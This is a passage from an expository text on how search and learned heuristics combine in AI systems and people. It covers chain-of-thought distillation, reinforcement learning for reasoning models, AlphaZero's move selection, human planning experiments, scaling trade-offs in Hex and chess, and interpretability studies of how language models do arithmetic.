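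His figures also show how much depends on the starting language, which had 73 instructions. Given what the system had learned, the chance of picking the complete ten-instruction program was 9.3 × 10^−11. If someone had used hindsight to cut the language to the seven instructions that the puzzle needs, a random choice would have produced the solution with a probability of 1.2 × 10^−6, which is more than ten thousand times as high. But that smaller language would have been useless for most other problems.

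### Moving written steps into a single pass

Language models can store the results of slow work in a similar way. A model that writes a chain of thought works over many passes, and several researchers have tried to train models to reach the same answers without writing the steps. They often borrow labels from psychology, with *System 1* for fast, intuitive thinking and *System 2* for slow, deliberate thinking. Ping Yu and colleagues called a 2024 paper *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. Anthony and colleagues had earlier used the same comparison for their apprentice and expert. *Learning to Play* (2026) applies it to game programs generally, but cautions that nobody knows how similar the programs' thinking is to ours.

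In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) began with models they had trained to write out every step. To multiply 12 by 34, such a model writes 48 + 360 before giving 408. They then deleted the steps from the training examples a few symbols at a time, starting from the beginning, and kept training the model to produce what remained. By the end, the model had to give the answer immediately.

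The table compares the accuracy of this method with training on answers alone and with writing the steps out in full.

| Model and task | Answers only | Steps gradually removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, two 4-digit numbers | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, two 9-digit numbers | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small, school word problems | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| Phi-3 3.8B, school word problems | 28% | 31% | 74% |
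| Mistral 7B, school word problems | 38% | 51% | 68% |

For nine-digit numbers, the model learned to answer without writing out a chain of about 246 symbols, which made it 11 times faster. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) described an earlier method, which trained one network to predict the internal activity of another that wrote its steps. That method reached only 10 per cent accuracy on five-digit numbers, compared with 95 per cent for gradually removing the written steps.

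The gains were much smaller on word problems. One likely reason is that long multiplication follows the same steps every time, whereas each word problem needs its own. Because multiplication is a fixed procedure, these results don't show that a network can absorb a search full of dead ends. The amount of work that fits into one pass is also limited. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small couldn't absorb the whole chain of steps, but when it absorbed part of the chain, it got more than 70 per cent of the answers right and was four times as fast as when it wrote out every step.

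These models were small even at the time of the experiments. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has since studied the method mathematically on a simple task, deciding whether a selected set of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. With 16 selected digits, a model can compare them in pairs, then compare the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 steps in four layers. Training removes one layer of steps at a time, instead of a few steps at a time. Meanwhile, developers of the most capable models have mostly moved toward training them to write longer chains of thought.

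### Why reasoning models start with heuristics

Reasoning models acquire heuristics first, whereas AlphaZero searches from the beginning and acquires them gradually. Developers train a *base model* to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text, which gives it a store of facts, habits and familiar patterns of argument. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, an automatic check marks each answer, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The model can learn to try an approach in its chain of thought, detect a mistake and start again, which looks much more like search than an immediate answer does.

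Language models train on text first so that they make sensible attempts often enough for the automatic check to be useful. A model with random parameters would produce gibberish. If it chose each of 100 symbols from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 10^470 possible answers, and it would almost never produce a correct one to learn from. AlphaZero gets useful results from the start because chess games between players who move at random still finish, and some have a winner.

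AlphaGo, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, followed the same order. According to Anthony and colleagues, its developers first trained a network to predict human moves in 30 million positions and then used reinforcement learning. AlphaZero showed that a program could do without human examples in a game where simulations take little compute and the result is definite, but few problems that people give a language model meet both conditions.

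### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If the heuristics come from text, later training may only make a model use abilities it already had. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is mostly what happens. They drew many answers from each model and counted a problem as within its reach if any answer was correct. Models' reasoning after reinforcement learning was already among the answers their base models could give. The range of problems within reach often narrowed as training went on. Six training methods gave similar results.

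Training can raise a model's average success rate per attempt while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate has risen from 6 to 45 per cent. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve A and would have a 98 per cent chance of solving B, while the trained model could still solve only A.

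Yue and colleagues found that distillation, by contrast, can extend a model's range, because the model learns from a teacher's reasoning that it would not have produced itself. They attribute the limit they observed to current reinforcement learning methods, and leave open whether better methods could overcome it.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, by contrast, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the training follows a curriculum that builds up to hard problems. We can expect a curriculum to matter because a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will probably never be rewarded for it if training allows only a thousand. Training on easier problems first can make the necessary steps more common, until some attempts at the hard problem succeed. DreamCoder and the Optimal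 Ordered Problem Solver both needed this kind of help.

The disagreement also depends on what it means for a base model to have an ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate to 95 per cent per step, the model will succeed in more than a third of its attempts. The solution was possible before training, just as the Tower of Hanoi program was in Schmidhuber's search space from the beginning. Training still adds something, because a heuristic usually works by making a good option easier to find among those that already exist.

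Yue and colleagues' finding therefore matters mainly to someone who can make many attempts and recognise the correct one, because that person is worse off when the model's range narrows. For someone who will see only one answer, training that makes a rare success reliable makes the model more capable in every practical sense.

### Programs that write heuristics to order

In most of these systems, heuristics emerge gradually from practice. A program can also propose explicit heuristics and test them, an approach Douglas Lenat tried long before language models. His program AM started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics for finding interesting new concepts. One heuristic was to take an operation on two things and see what happens when both are the same, which turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling. AM rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's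 conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, but then made little further progress.

Lenat concluded that a fixed set of heuristics becomes less productive as a field develops, because new concepts need heuristics of their own. He thought other heuristics could discover these, without a separate kind of rule, since heuristics are themselves a subject that heuristics can be used to investigate. He based his next program, EURISKO, on this idea.

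Getting a program to discover new heuristics proved much harder than Lenat had expected. He explains in *EURISKO* that AM had created mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language LISP. LISP is so closely related to mathematics that the changed code often defined another sensible concept. The same kinds of change to the code of a heuristic almost always made it useless or worse. Lenat therefore designed a language that divided each heuristic into dozens of labelled parts, such as its conditions and its actions, so that a small change usually produced another meaningful rule. Using this language, his program EURISKO worked in eight areas, including the design of naval fleets and computer chips, and found some useful new heuristics. But whenever it tried to rewrite the code that controlled its own operation, it introduced bugs.

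Language models ease this difficulty, because they have learned from a great deal of human code and the variations they write usually make sense. Planners, which are programs that find a sequence of actions leading to a goal, have traditionally relied on general heuristics that work in any setting, since designing a special one for each setting takes an expert's time. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) use language models to write the special heuristics in Python. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes a similar system that writes them in Rust. In many cases, this system matched the best planners for problems involving numerical quantities.

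The model writes its heuristic as code before planning begins, and an ordinary search algorithm then uses it to find a plan. Because the search checks every action against the rules, a bad heuristic can waste time or lead to an unnecessarily long plan, but it can't produce an invalid one. People can also read and test the code, which they can't easily do with the heuristics inside a network.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, writes, tests and revises many kinds of programs, using the same cycle that produced the heuristics for 20×20 sliding-tile puzzles. One result was a heuristic for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The process needs a score that a computer can calculate thousands of times, which is easy to provide for wasted computing capacity and much harder for a doctor's judgement about a rash.

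## How search and heuristics share one decision

Training can compress a search into a single pass through a network, but most strong game programs still search while they play. They look some way ahead and use a heuristic to judge the positions where they stop. This is the most common way to combine search and heuristics, but it doesn't specify how far ahead to look.

### Searching a few steps and estimating the rest

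Suppose a chess program's evaluation function adds up the values of the program's pieces and subtracts the values of the opponent's, counting 1 point for a pawn and 9 for a queen. The two sides are level. The program can either capture a pawn with its queen or move a bishop to a safe square. Immediately after the move, the capture scores +1 and the bishop move scores 0, so the evaluation function ranks the capture higher.

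Looking one move further reverses the choice. Another piece was defending the pawn, so the opponent can take the queen, which changes the score to 1 − 9 = −8.

| Program's move | Score right after it | Scores after the opponent's possible replies | Score after the best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | +1 | −8 or +1 | −8 |
| Bishop to a safe square | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sensible opponent picks the reply that is worst for the program, so each move is worth only the lowest score in its row. The program now moves the bishop. It uses the same crude evaluation function as before, but applies it to positions after the opponent has replied. It can still make the same mistake at a greater depth. If it searches three moves ahead and the third is a queen capture, it will again count the pawn without considering the reply.

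The same idea works without an opponent. If a person or program looks k steps ahead, the value of a course of action is

value = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r₍ₖ₋₁₎ + γ^k V

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards that the search predicts, V is the heuristic's estimate of all rewards after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, predicted rewards of 0 and 10, and an estimate of 20 for the rest, the value is 0 + 9 + 16.2 = 25.2. The value depends only on the heuristic when k is zero, only on the search when k reaches the end of the problem, and on both in between.

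### How AlphaZero chooses what to examine next

A search that looks equally far along every line spends most of its time on bad moves. AlphaZero searches more selectively. Each simulation follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the network hasn't evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the result goes into a running average for every move on that line. At each step along the way, the program follows the move with the highest total, using a rule that *Chess AI* (2021) gives in full:

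total(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

- Q(a) is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that tried move a, so the first term favours moves that have turned out well.
- P(a) is the probability that the policy gives the move, so the second term favours moves that looked good at first sight.
- N(a) counts how often simulations have tried the move, and N counts the tries for all moves from this position. The second term shrinks as a move gets more than its share of attention.
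- c sets how much the second term matters.

Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position with three possible moves, and c is 2.5.

| Move | P | Times tried | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 70 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Y | 0.3 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Z | 0.1 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

The next simulation tries Z because its results have been good and it has been tried only a few times, even though the policy gave it a low probability. If this simulation ends in a position with an evaluation of −0.6, Z's average falls to 0.15 and its total to 0.51, and the following simulation tries Y. After the last simulation, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often. This is safer than playing the move with the highest average, because a high average may come from a few lucky tries.

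The constant c changes little during a short search. With the settings in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), it starts at 2.5 and reaches about 2.54 after 800 simulations and 4.3 after 100,000. *AlphaViT* (2024) keeps c fixed.

AlphaZero therefore uses heuristics in two places. In the formula b^d for the amount of computation lookahead needs, the policy reduces b, the number of moves worth trying, and the evaluation function reduces d, the number of steps to search. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, which it beat. AlphaZero's network does far more computation on each position, so the reduction in total computation is much smaller than these figures suggest. The policy can also cause the search to miss a good move. If the policy gives that move a probability of 0.001, the move's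 second term in the example is only 0.025 before the first try, and the search may never examine it.

### Planning until habit takes over

People can use habits in place of the evaluation function. In this research, a habit is a stored estimate of how rewarding a choice has been, and people can use it without thinking about what the choice leads to. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) tested whether people plan a step or two ahead and then rely on habit for the rest.

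Thirty students played a three-stage game. They first chose between two pictures, and that choice took them to one of two further pairs. Their choice from that pair took them to one of four final pictures, only one of which carried a point. Each choice led to its usual destination 70 per cent of the time and to another one the other 30 per cent. The point stayed in one place for about five rounds and then moved.

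The unusual transitions make it possible to tell the strategies apart. Someone who plans both steps aims for the final picture that just paid. Someone who plans one step aims for the pair of pictures that came before it, and then trusts habit. A person who uses only habit repeats the first choice. After a win, the strategies predict different first choices in the next round:

| Transitions in the winning round | Plan two steps | Plan one step, then use habit | Use habit only |
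|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, then usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, then unusual | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Unusual, then usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Unusual, then unusual | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Half the students had two seconds for each response, and the other half had 0.7 seconds. Both groups' first choices fitted a mixture of two-step planning and one-step planning combined with habit, with no need for a pure habit strategy. The rushed group planned less and relied more on the one-step strategy. When only one choice remained, habit had a weight of 0.59 in the rushed group and 0.37 in the other.

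The rushed students' choices followed a pattern. Planning only one step ahead, without consulting habits, would not explain it, because the first stage never awarded any points and a person who planned this way would have had no reason to prefer either picture.

The effect of time pressure is less certain than the mixture. Each group had only 15 people, and the difference in the one-step strategy appeared after wins but not after losses. The rushed students also played 500 rounds while the others played 350, which might have strengthened their habits, although the point moved so often that old habits would soon have been out of date.

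### Whether better players search further

De Groot found that chess masters consider about as many possibilities as weaker players, which suggests that practice improves the heuristic more than the search. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, came to a different conclusion using a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is simple enough to model closely, but it has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions.

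The researchers explained people's moves with a program that combines search with a heuristic. The heuristic counts patterns of pieces and weights each one. The search repeatedly extends the line of play that currently looks best for both sides and drops moves that look poor. The program ignores some patterns at random to imitate lapses of attention. The researchers adjusted the program until it chose moves like a particular person, which let them estimate how many moves ahead that person planned, how often they overlooked a pattern, and how closely their heuristic matched the true value of positions.

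Thirty people played in five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all, and their playing strength rose by about 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The quality of the heuristic fell slightly, which cost about 7 points. (The remaining 15 or so points are unexplained.)

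This complicates the idea that practice turns search into heuristics, because here practice also led to more search. One reason may be that the players arrived with a fairly good heuristic. Among 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones, the heuristic started out worse, and both it and planning depth improved over their first 100 games. In chess, where many useful patterns are far from obvious, the researchers expect that experts also gain a lot from better heuristics.

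In another experiment, 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, they planned further but played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of planning further.

The estimated depths, about four to six moves, are higher than players usually report. They depend on the model, which often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A version that stops when the choice is unlikely to change gives lower estimates, but they still increase with experience.

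In *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the study, Gobet and Waters (2023) describe the wider debate as being about whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. The two may be harder to separate than this suggests, since stronger players were also better at remembering the patterns that the model uses. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who see these patterns clearly can evaluate each position faster and so look further ahead in the same time. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* argues that people facing an unfamiliar game imagine play quickly and not very far ahead. It compares this with an expert model that searches about five moves deep, a figure based on people who had played four-in-a-row for hours.

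### Exchanging training for search

If a good heuristic saves search, we should be able to measure how much. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used a version of AlphaZero to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He stopped at 9×9 because it was the largest board on which the Hex program MoHex could play perfectly and so provide a fixed standard.

The computation needed to learn perfect play grew about sevenfold with each increase in board size, or by a factor of 7^6 (roughly 118,000) from 3×3 to 9×9. Each square can hold a black piece, a white piece or nothing, so the number of possible arrangements grows by a factor of 3^72, about 2 × 10^34, over the same range, though many of these arrangements could never occur in a game. Learning therefore took much more computation on larger boards, but the increase was far smaller than the growth in the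 number of arrangements.

On a Hex board of a given size, ten times as much training computation raised a program's strength by about 500 Elo points, until it approached perfect play. A program with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two thirds of the games. The results were so regular that Jones could use experiments on smaller boards to predict how much computation good play would require on larger ones. He suggests that this regularity may be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules, but *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago.

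Jones then varied how much the programs searched during play. On the 9×9 board, the only size for which Jones shows this result, training a network ten times as much let a program reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. If a program needs to examine 450 positions per move to reach a certain strength, a program using a network of the same size with ten times the training needs about 30, and one with a hundred times the training needs about two. The search can't shrink below one position, because the program is then using the network alone.

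The trade-off seems to favour training, but training takes much more computation than a single search. Suppose the original training used as much computation as a million of the original searches. Training ten times longer uses as much extra computation as nine million searches and saves fourteen fifteenths of a search on every move, so it takes about 9.6 million moves to recover the extra computation. Jones similarly explains that training takes more computation because it has to improve play across all the positions that might come up, while a search has to find a good move in only one. Training a heuristic is therefore worthwhile when the same kind of problem keeps returning, but searching takes less computation for a problem that someone will meet only once.

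Training did not do away with search even here, because every network learned from games in which the program searched 64 positions per move.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took this exchange as far as they could in chess. They collected 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds rating each legal move in every position. This produced about 15 billion ratings and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the ratings. To play, the program picks the legal move with the highest predicted rating.

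The network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in short games on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost exactly as many as AlphaZero solved with 400 simulations per move. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles' starting positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers.

The researchers also ran a tournament between programs with and without search. The ratings below come from that tournament and aren't comparable with the Lichess rating of 2895.

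| Program | Policy alone | Evaluation function alone | With 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Its evaluation function alone was nearly as strong as AlphaZero with search, so a better heuristic can make up for several hundred simulations. But Leela with search was still 440 Elo points stronger than its evaluation function alone, enough to score about 93 per cent against it.

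Ruoss and colleagues' transformer reached an Elo rating of 2299, while the Stockfish search it had learned from reached 2711. At that gap, the network would be expected to score fewer than nine points in 100 games against Stockfish. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters had added 234 Elo points, but roughly doubling it from there added only 40. The researchers leave open whether a still larger network would close the gap.

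Search also helped the network on Lichess. When several moves all looked certain to win, the network had no basis for choosing between them. It could start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and eventually fail to win, much as a player who follows Manhattan distance can alternate between two arrangements of tiles. The researchers therefore had the program consult Stockfish when its top five moves all had predicted winning chances above 99 per cent. This indecision may also partly explain why the network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299, since programs make their opponent finish hopeless games that people tend to resign. The network also made occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more reliably than people do.

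Newer networks do better. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its policy. In the researchers' own test, it won all five games against a player rated above 2100. By itself, this is weak evidence of grandmaster strength, because grandmasters are much stronger than that player.

"Without search" in all these cases means without search during the game. The transformer had learned from Stockfish's searches, and AlphaZero and Leela from their own, so the results don't show that a network could have become this strong if nobody had ever searched. (They also leave open whether the network does some looking ahead within its layers.)

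### Deciding when to stop thinking

A chess network does the same amount of computation for an obvious recapture as for a difficult sacrifice. A system that can also search has to decide when searching is worthwhile, which is the problem of arbitration. Researchers who study it often start from the *value of computation*:

value of computation = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the computation

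Suppose a chess player thinks that move A wins 60 per cent of the time and move B 55 per cent. There is a 20 per cent chance that another minute of thought would show that B wins 75 per cent of the time, and an 80 per cent chance that it would show that B wins only 50 per cent. Without the extra minute, the player chooses A and wins 60 per cent of the time. A player who takes the minute can switch to B when B turns out better, and so wins 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 60 = 63 per cent of the time. The extra thought is worthwhile if having one minute less later in the game lowers the player's chance of winning by less than three percentage points.

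If B could never turn out better than 58 per cent, the minute would be wasted, because nothing the player learned about B could change the decision. So an uncertain option may deserve much more thought than a close choice between two well-understood ones.

*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* applies this reasoning to habits. As habits become more accurate, further planning is less likely to change the choice, so an experienced person should plan less. The change should be gradual, while earlier theories predicted a sudden switch from planning to habit. Practice can also deepen planning, as it did for the four-in-a-row players. Their results need not contradict the prediction, because their heuristics did not improve in the laboratory, and if they had learned to evaluate positions faster, each step of search also took less time.

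Several kinds of evidence suggest that people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort roughly in this way. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* gave people puzzles that required planning between one and eight steps ahead to collect a set of gems. At every level, people's first attempts best matched a planning program that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzle required. In a 2017 study by Kool, Gershman and colleagues, people planned more when the rewards were larger, but only in a task where planning brought more reward than habit. Van Opheusden and colleagues could partly predict how long people took over a move by having their program stop when more search was unlikely to change its choice (a correlation of 0.35). They also cite work by Callaway and colleagues, which found that people were close to optimal in deciding when to stop planning.

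A system can't calculate the exact value of a computation without doing it, so it needs a way to estimate that value with little computation. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths have proposed that people learn from experience how accurate and how slow each of their strategies is on different kinds of problem, and choose the one with the best expected balance of accuracy and speed. On this account, people use a heuristic to decide whether to search.

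A computer program can also build arbitration into the order in which it consults its methods. Epstein and Petrovic (2008), in *Learning Expertise with Bounded Rationality and Self-awareness*, describe a system called FORR that has three tiers:

1. It first applies rules that are always right, such as making a move that wins the game at once.
2. If these don't settle the matter, it looks for a plan that solves part of the problem, such as a route around an obstacle in a maze.
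3. If there is no such plan, its less reliable heuristics vote. FORR learns how much weight to give each one for each class of problems.

The researchers tested FORR on problems that require assigning a value to every variable without breaking any constraint. On one class of problems, the best pair of heuristics solved 92 per cent and examined about 430 partial solutions per problem, while FORR's learned mixture solved all of them and examined about 31. On another class, the mixture again examined the fewest partial solutions, but it took 5.1 seconds where a pair of heuristics took 3.3, presumably because consulting so many heuristics took more time than the smaller search saved, which is another instance of the utility problem.

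More search didn't always help FORR learn better either. Fewer of its training runs succeeded when it could examine up to 100,000 partial solutions per practice problem than when the limit was 5,000 or 10,000. Solutions it found only after a very long search were often poor examples to learn from.

### How long a language model should reason

Reasoning models face the same decision each time they could answer or continue their chain of thought. Suppose another thousand words of reasoning would raise a model's chance of being right from 99 to 99.2 per cent on a simple sum, and from 30 to 50 per cent on a hard proof. The extra words take the same computation in both cases, but the gain in accuracy is a hundred times larger on the proof. A model that reasons equally long about everything will either waste computation on the sum, which researchers call *overthinking*, or stop too early on the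 proof.

Training that rewards only correct final answers can encourage overthinking, because a model loses nothing by repeatedly checking an easy sum. Developers can let users choose how much effort the model makes, send easy questions to a faster model, or subtract a small penalty for length during training. If the penalty for a thousand words is one hundredth of the reward for a correct answer, the extra reasoning in the example is worthwhile for the proof, where it gains 0.2 of that reward, but not for the sum, where it gains 0.002. Such a penalty rewards the model for acting on the value of computation, without developers having to program the calculation.

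The model still has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong before it has finished reasoning, and it can learn to do this only from its training problems. A hard question that looks like a familiar easy one would then get too little reasoning, even though the heuristic is least reliable on such questions.

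## What trained networks contain: heuristics, algorithms or both

A network that correctly adds three-digit numbers in a single forward pass may have stored the answers to common sums, learned an exact method for any sum, or learned a collection of rough rules that together usually give the right answer. Researchers often can't tell which from the answers alone, so in *mechanistic interpretability* they look inside the network and experiment on its parts.

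### How researchers test what a part does

A transformer processes text in a series of layers. Each layer has *attention heads*, which copy information from one place in the text to another, and thousands of *neurons*, which do much of the calculating. A neuron computes one number, its *activation*, which makes some answers more likely and others less likely, directly or through later layers.

Researchers can find out what information the activations carry by training a *probe*, a very simple program that predicts something from them, such as the answer to a sum. But a probe may pick up information that the network never uses, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the network's answer changes as they predicted. They can switch off part of the network by setting its activation to zero or to its average (*ablation*), or replace its activation with one from a different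 problem (*activation patching*).

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used these methods on Llama 3 8B and three other open language models. To find the parts that matter for 226 − 68, they first recorded the model's activations on an unrelated sum, such as 21 + 17. They then ran it on 226 − 68 with one part's activation replaced by the recorded one. If the part matters, the answer 158 should become less likely and 38 more likely. They measured this with

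effect = ½ × [(q′ − q)/q + (p − p′)/p′]

where p and p′ are the probabilities of 158 before and after the change, and q and q′ are those of 38. If the change lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03, the effect is ½ × (2 + 1) = 1.5. A part with no influence has an effect of zero.

The next step was to check that the important parts, together called a *circuit*, were enough by themselves. The researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average activation and calculated

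faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (whole model's score − baseline)

The score is the strength of the correct answer divided by the strength of the strongest answer, and the baseline is the score with every part set to its average. If the baseline is 0.5 and the whole model scores 1, a circuit that scores 0.98 has a faithfulness of 0.96, the average the researchers found across the four arithmetic operations. On any one sum, a score of 0.98 means that another answer was slightly stronger than the correct one, so a faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 96 per cent of sums right.

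### Arithmetic by partial rules

When Llama 3 8B does arithmetic, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the end of the problem, and neurons in the second half of the network's layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 per cent, are enough to do this. Most respond to a simple pattern. One neuron is highly active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes the model more likely to output a number in that range. Others respond to even numbers, particular digits or particular remainders. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to types of rule like these, and call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

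Several rules of this kind can together solve an arithmetic problem that no single one can. Suppose four rules apply to 226 − 68, and each gives one point to every number that fits it. The first rule in this table is the neuron just described, and the other three are invented for illustration.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Ends in 8 | Between 140 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
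| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **158** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **4** |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Only 158 gets four points. It would still have the highest score without the rule for even numbers, because no other number fits the other three rules. Without the rule for the last digit, it would tie with the seven other even numbers between 150 and 164.

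The ablation results are consistent with this account. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on sums that fitted that type's rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, while accuracy on other sums generally fell less. The intact model's mistakes also seem to come from imprecise rules. More neurons were relevant to the sums it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

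Nikankin and colleagues also followed Pythia-6.9B through training. Its rules developed gradually, and switching off the relevant ones ruined its arithmetic at every stage they examined. They found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method, but they could have missed one because they started with the first saved copy that was good at arithmetic, from step 23,000 of 143,000.

The result may also depend on how the models read numbers. Llama 3 8B treats every number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, which makes it hard to learn the school method of adding one column at a time. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* describes a much smaller, one-layer network, trained only on addition, that works on separate digits. It handles the digits in parallel and uses different methods for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. The researchers predicted from this analysis that the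 network would do badly on a rare kind of sum, and an experiment confirmed the prediction.

### Approximate and exact paths in Claude

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a similar mixture in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a simplified copy of the model with parts that are easier to interpret than neurons, traced a calculation through the copy, and tested the result by altering activations in the original.

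For 36 + 59, one path estimates the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, and has in effect memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, because it is the only one that ends in 5.

When the researchers suppressed the part of the model that represents the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98. This answer was still about the right size, but its last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. However, suppressing the part for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the explanation is incomplete.

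One mathematical reason for the intermediate steps is that a neuron can't detect exactly the pairs that sum to 5 if it just adds a contribution from the first number to a contribution from the second and is active when the total is above zero. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, those two totals add up to more than zero. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four contributions, so they also add up to more than zero. At least one of them must therefore activate the neuron, although neither pair sums to 5. A network can avoid this problem by first detecting narrower facts, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and combining them in later layers.

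The part for 6 + 9 was also active when Claude predicted the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which is 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this part with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A memorised fact about digits can serve a general purpose if the rest of the network uses it whenever a problem calls for addition.

Claude's explanation didn't match any of this. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had presumably learned that explanation from text, separately from learning to add.

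### One addition mechanism for several tasks

More recent evidence suggests that a network can use something closer to an algorithm. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model seems to treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could have moved six places around it.

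To test this, the researchers copied the activations that represent the answer to 6 + 8 into a question about months. The model then tended to answer "February", whatever months the question mentioned. Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, tended to produce 14. Questions with totals of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they produced different numbers in this test, so the model hadn't yet converted the totals to months. When the model got a question about months wrong, the correct total still appeared in 63 per cent of tests, so many of its errors come from converting the total to a month.

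The researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons, which handle numbers, months, weekdays and hours. In Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company behind much of the work explains that the model represents numbers on several circles at once. Each circle is like a clock face that records a number's remainder after division. For 6 + 8, the calculation on four of these circles is:

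| Number of positions on the circle | 6 | 8 | Their sum on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

Neighbouring numbers are very close together on the circle with 100 positions. Goodfire suggests that the small circles, though seemingly redundant, help to tell these numbers apart. This is much like the division of work in Claude, where one path gives the approximate size and another the last digit.

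One of the model's errors also fits the explanation. When the researchers copied a total of 14 from a question about months into an ordinary sum, the model sometimes answered 114. The circles they found have 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 positions. Since 14 and 114 differ by 100, which is divisible by all of these, they occupy the same place on every circle.

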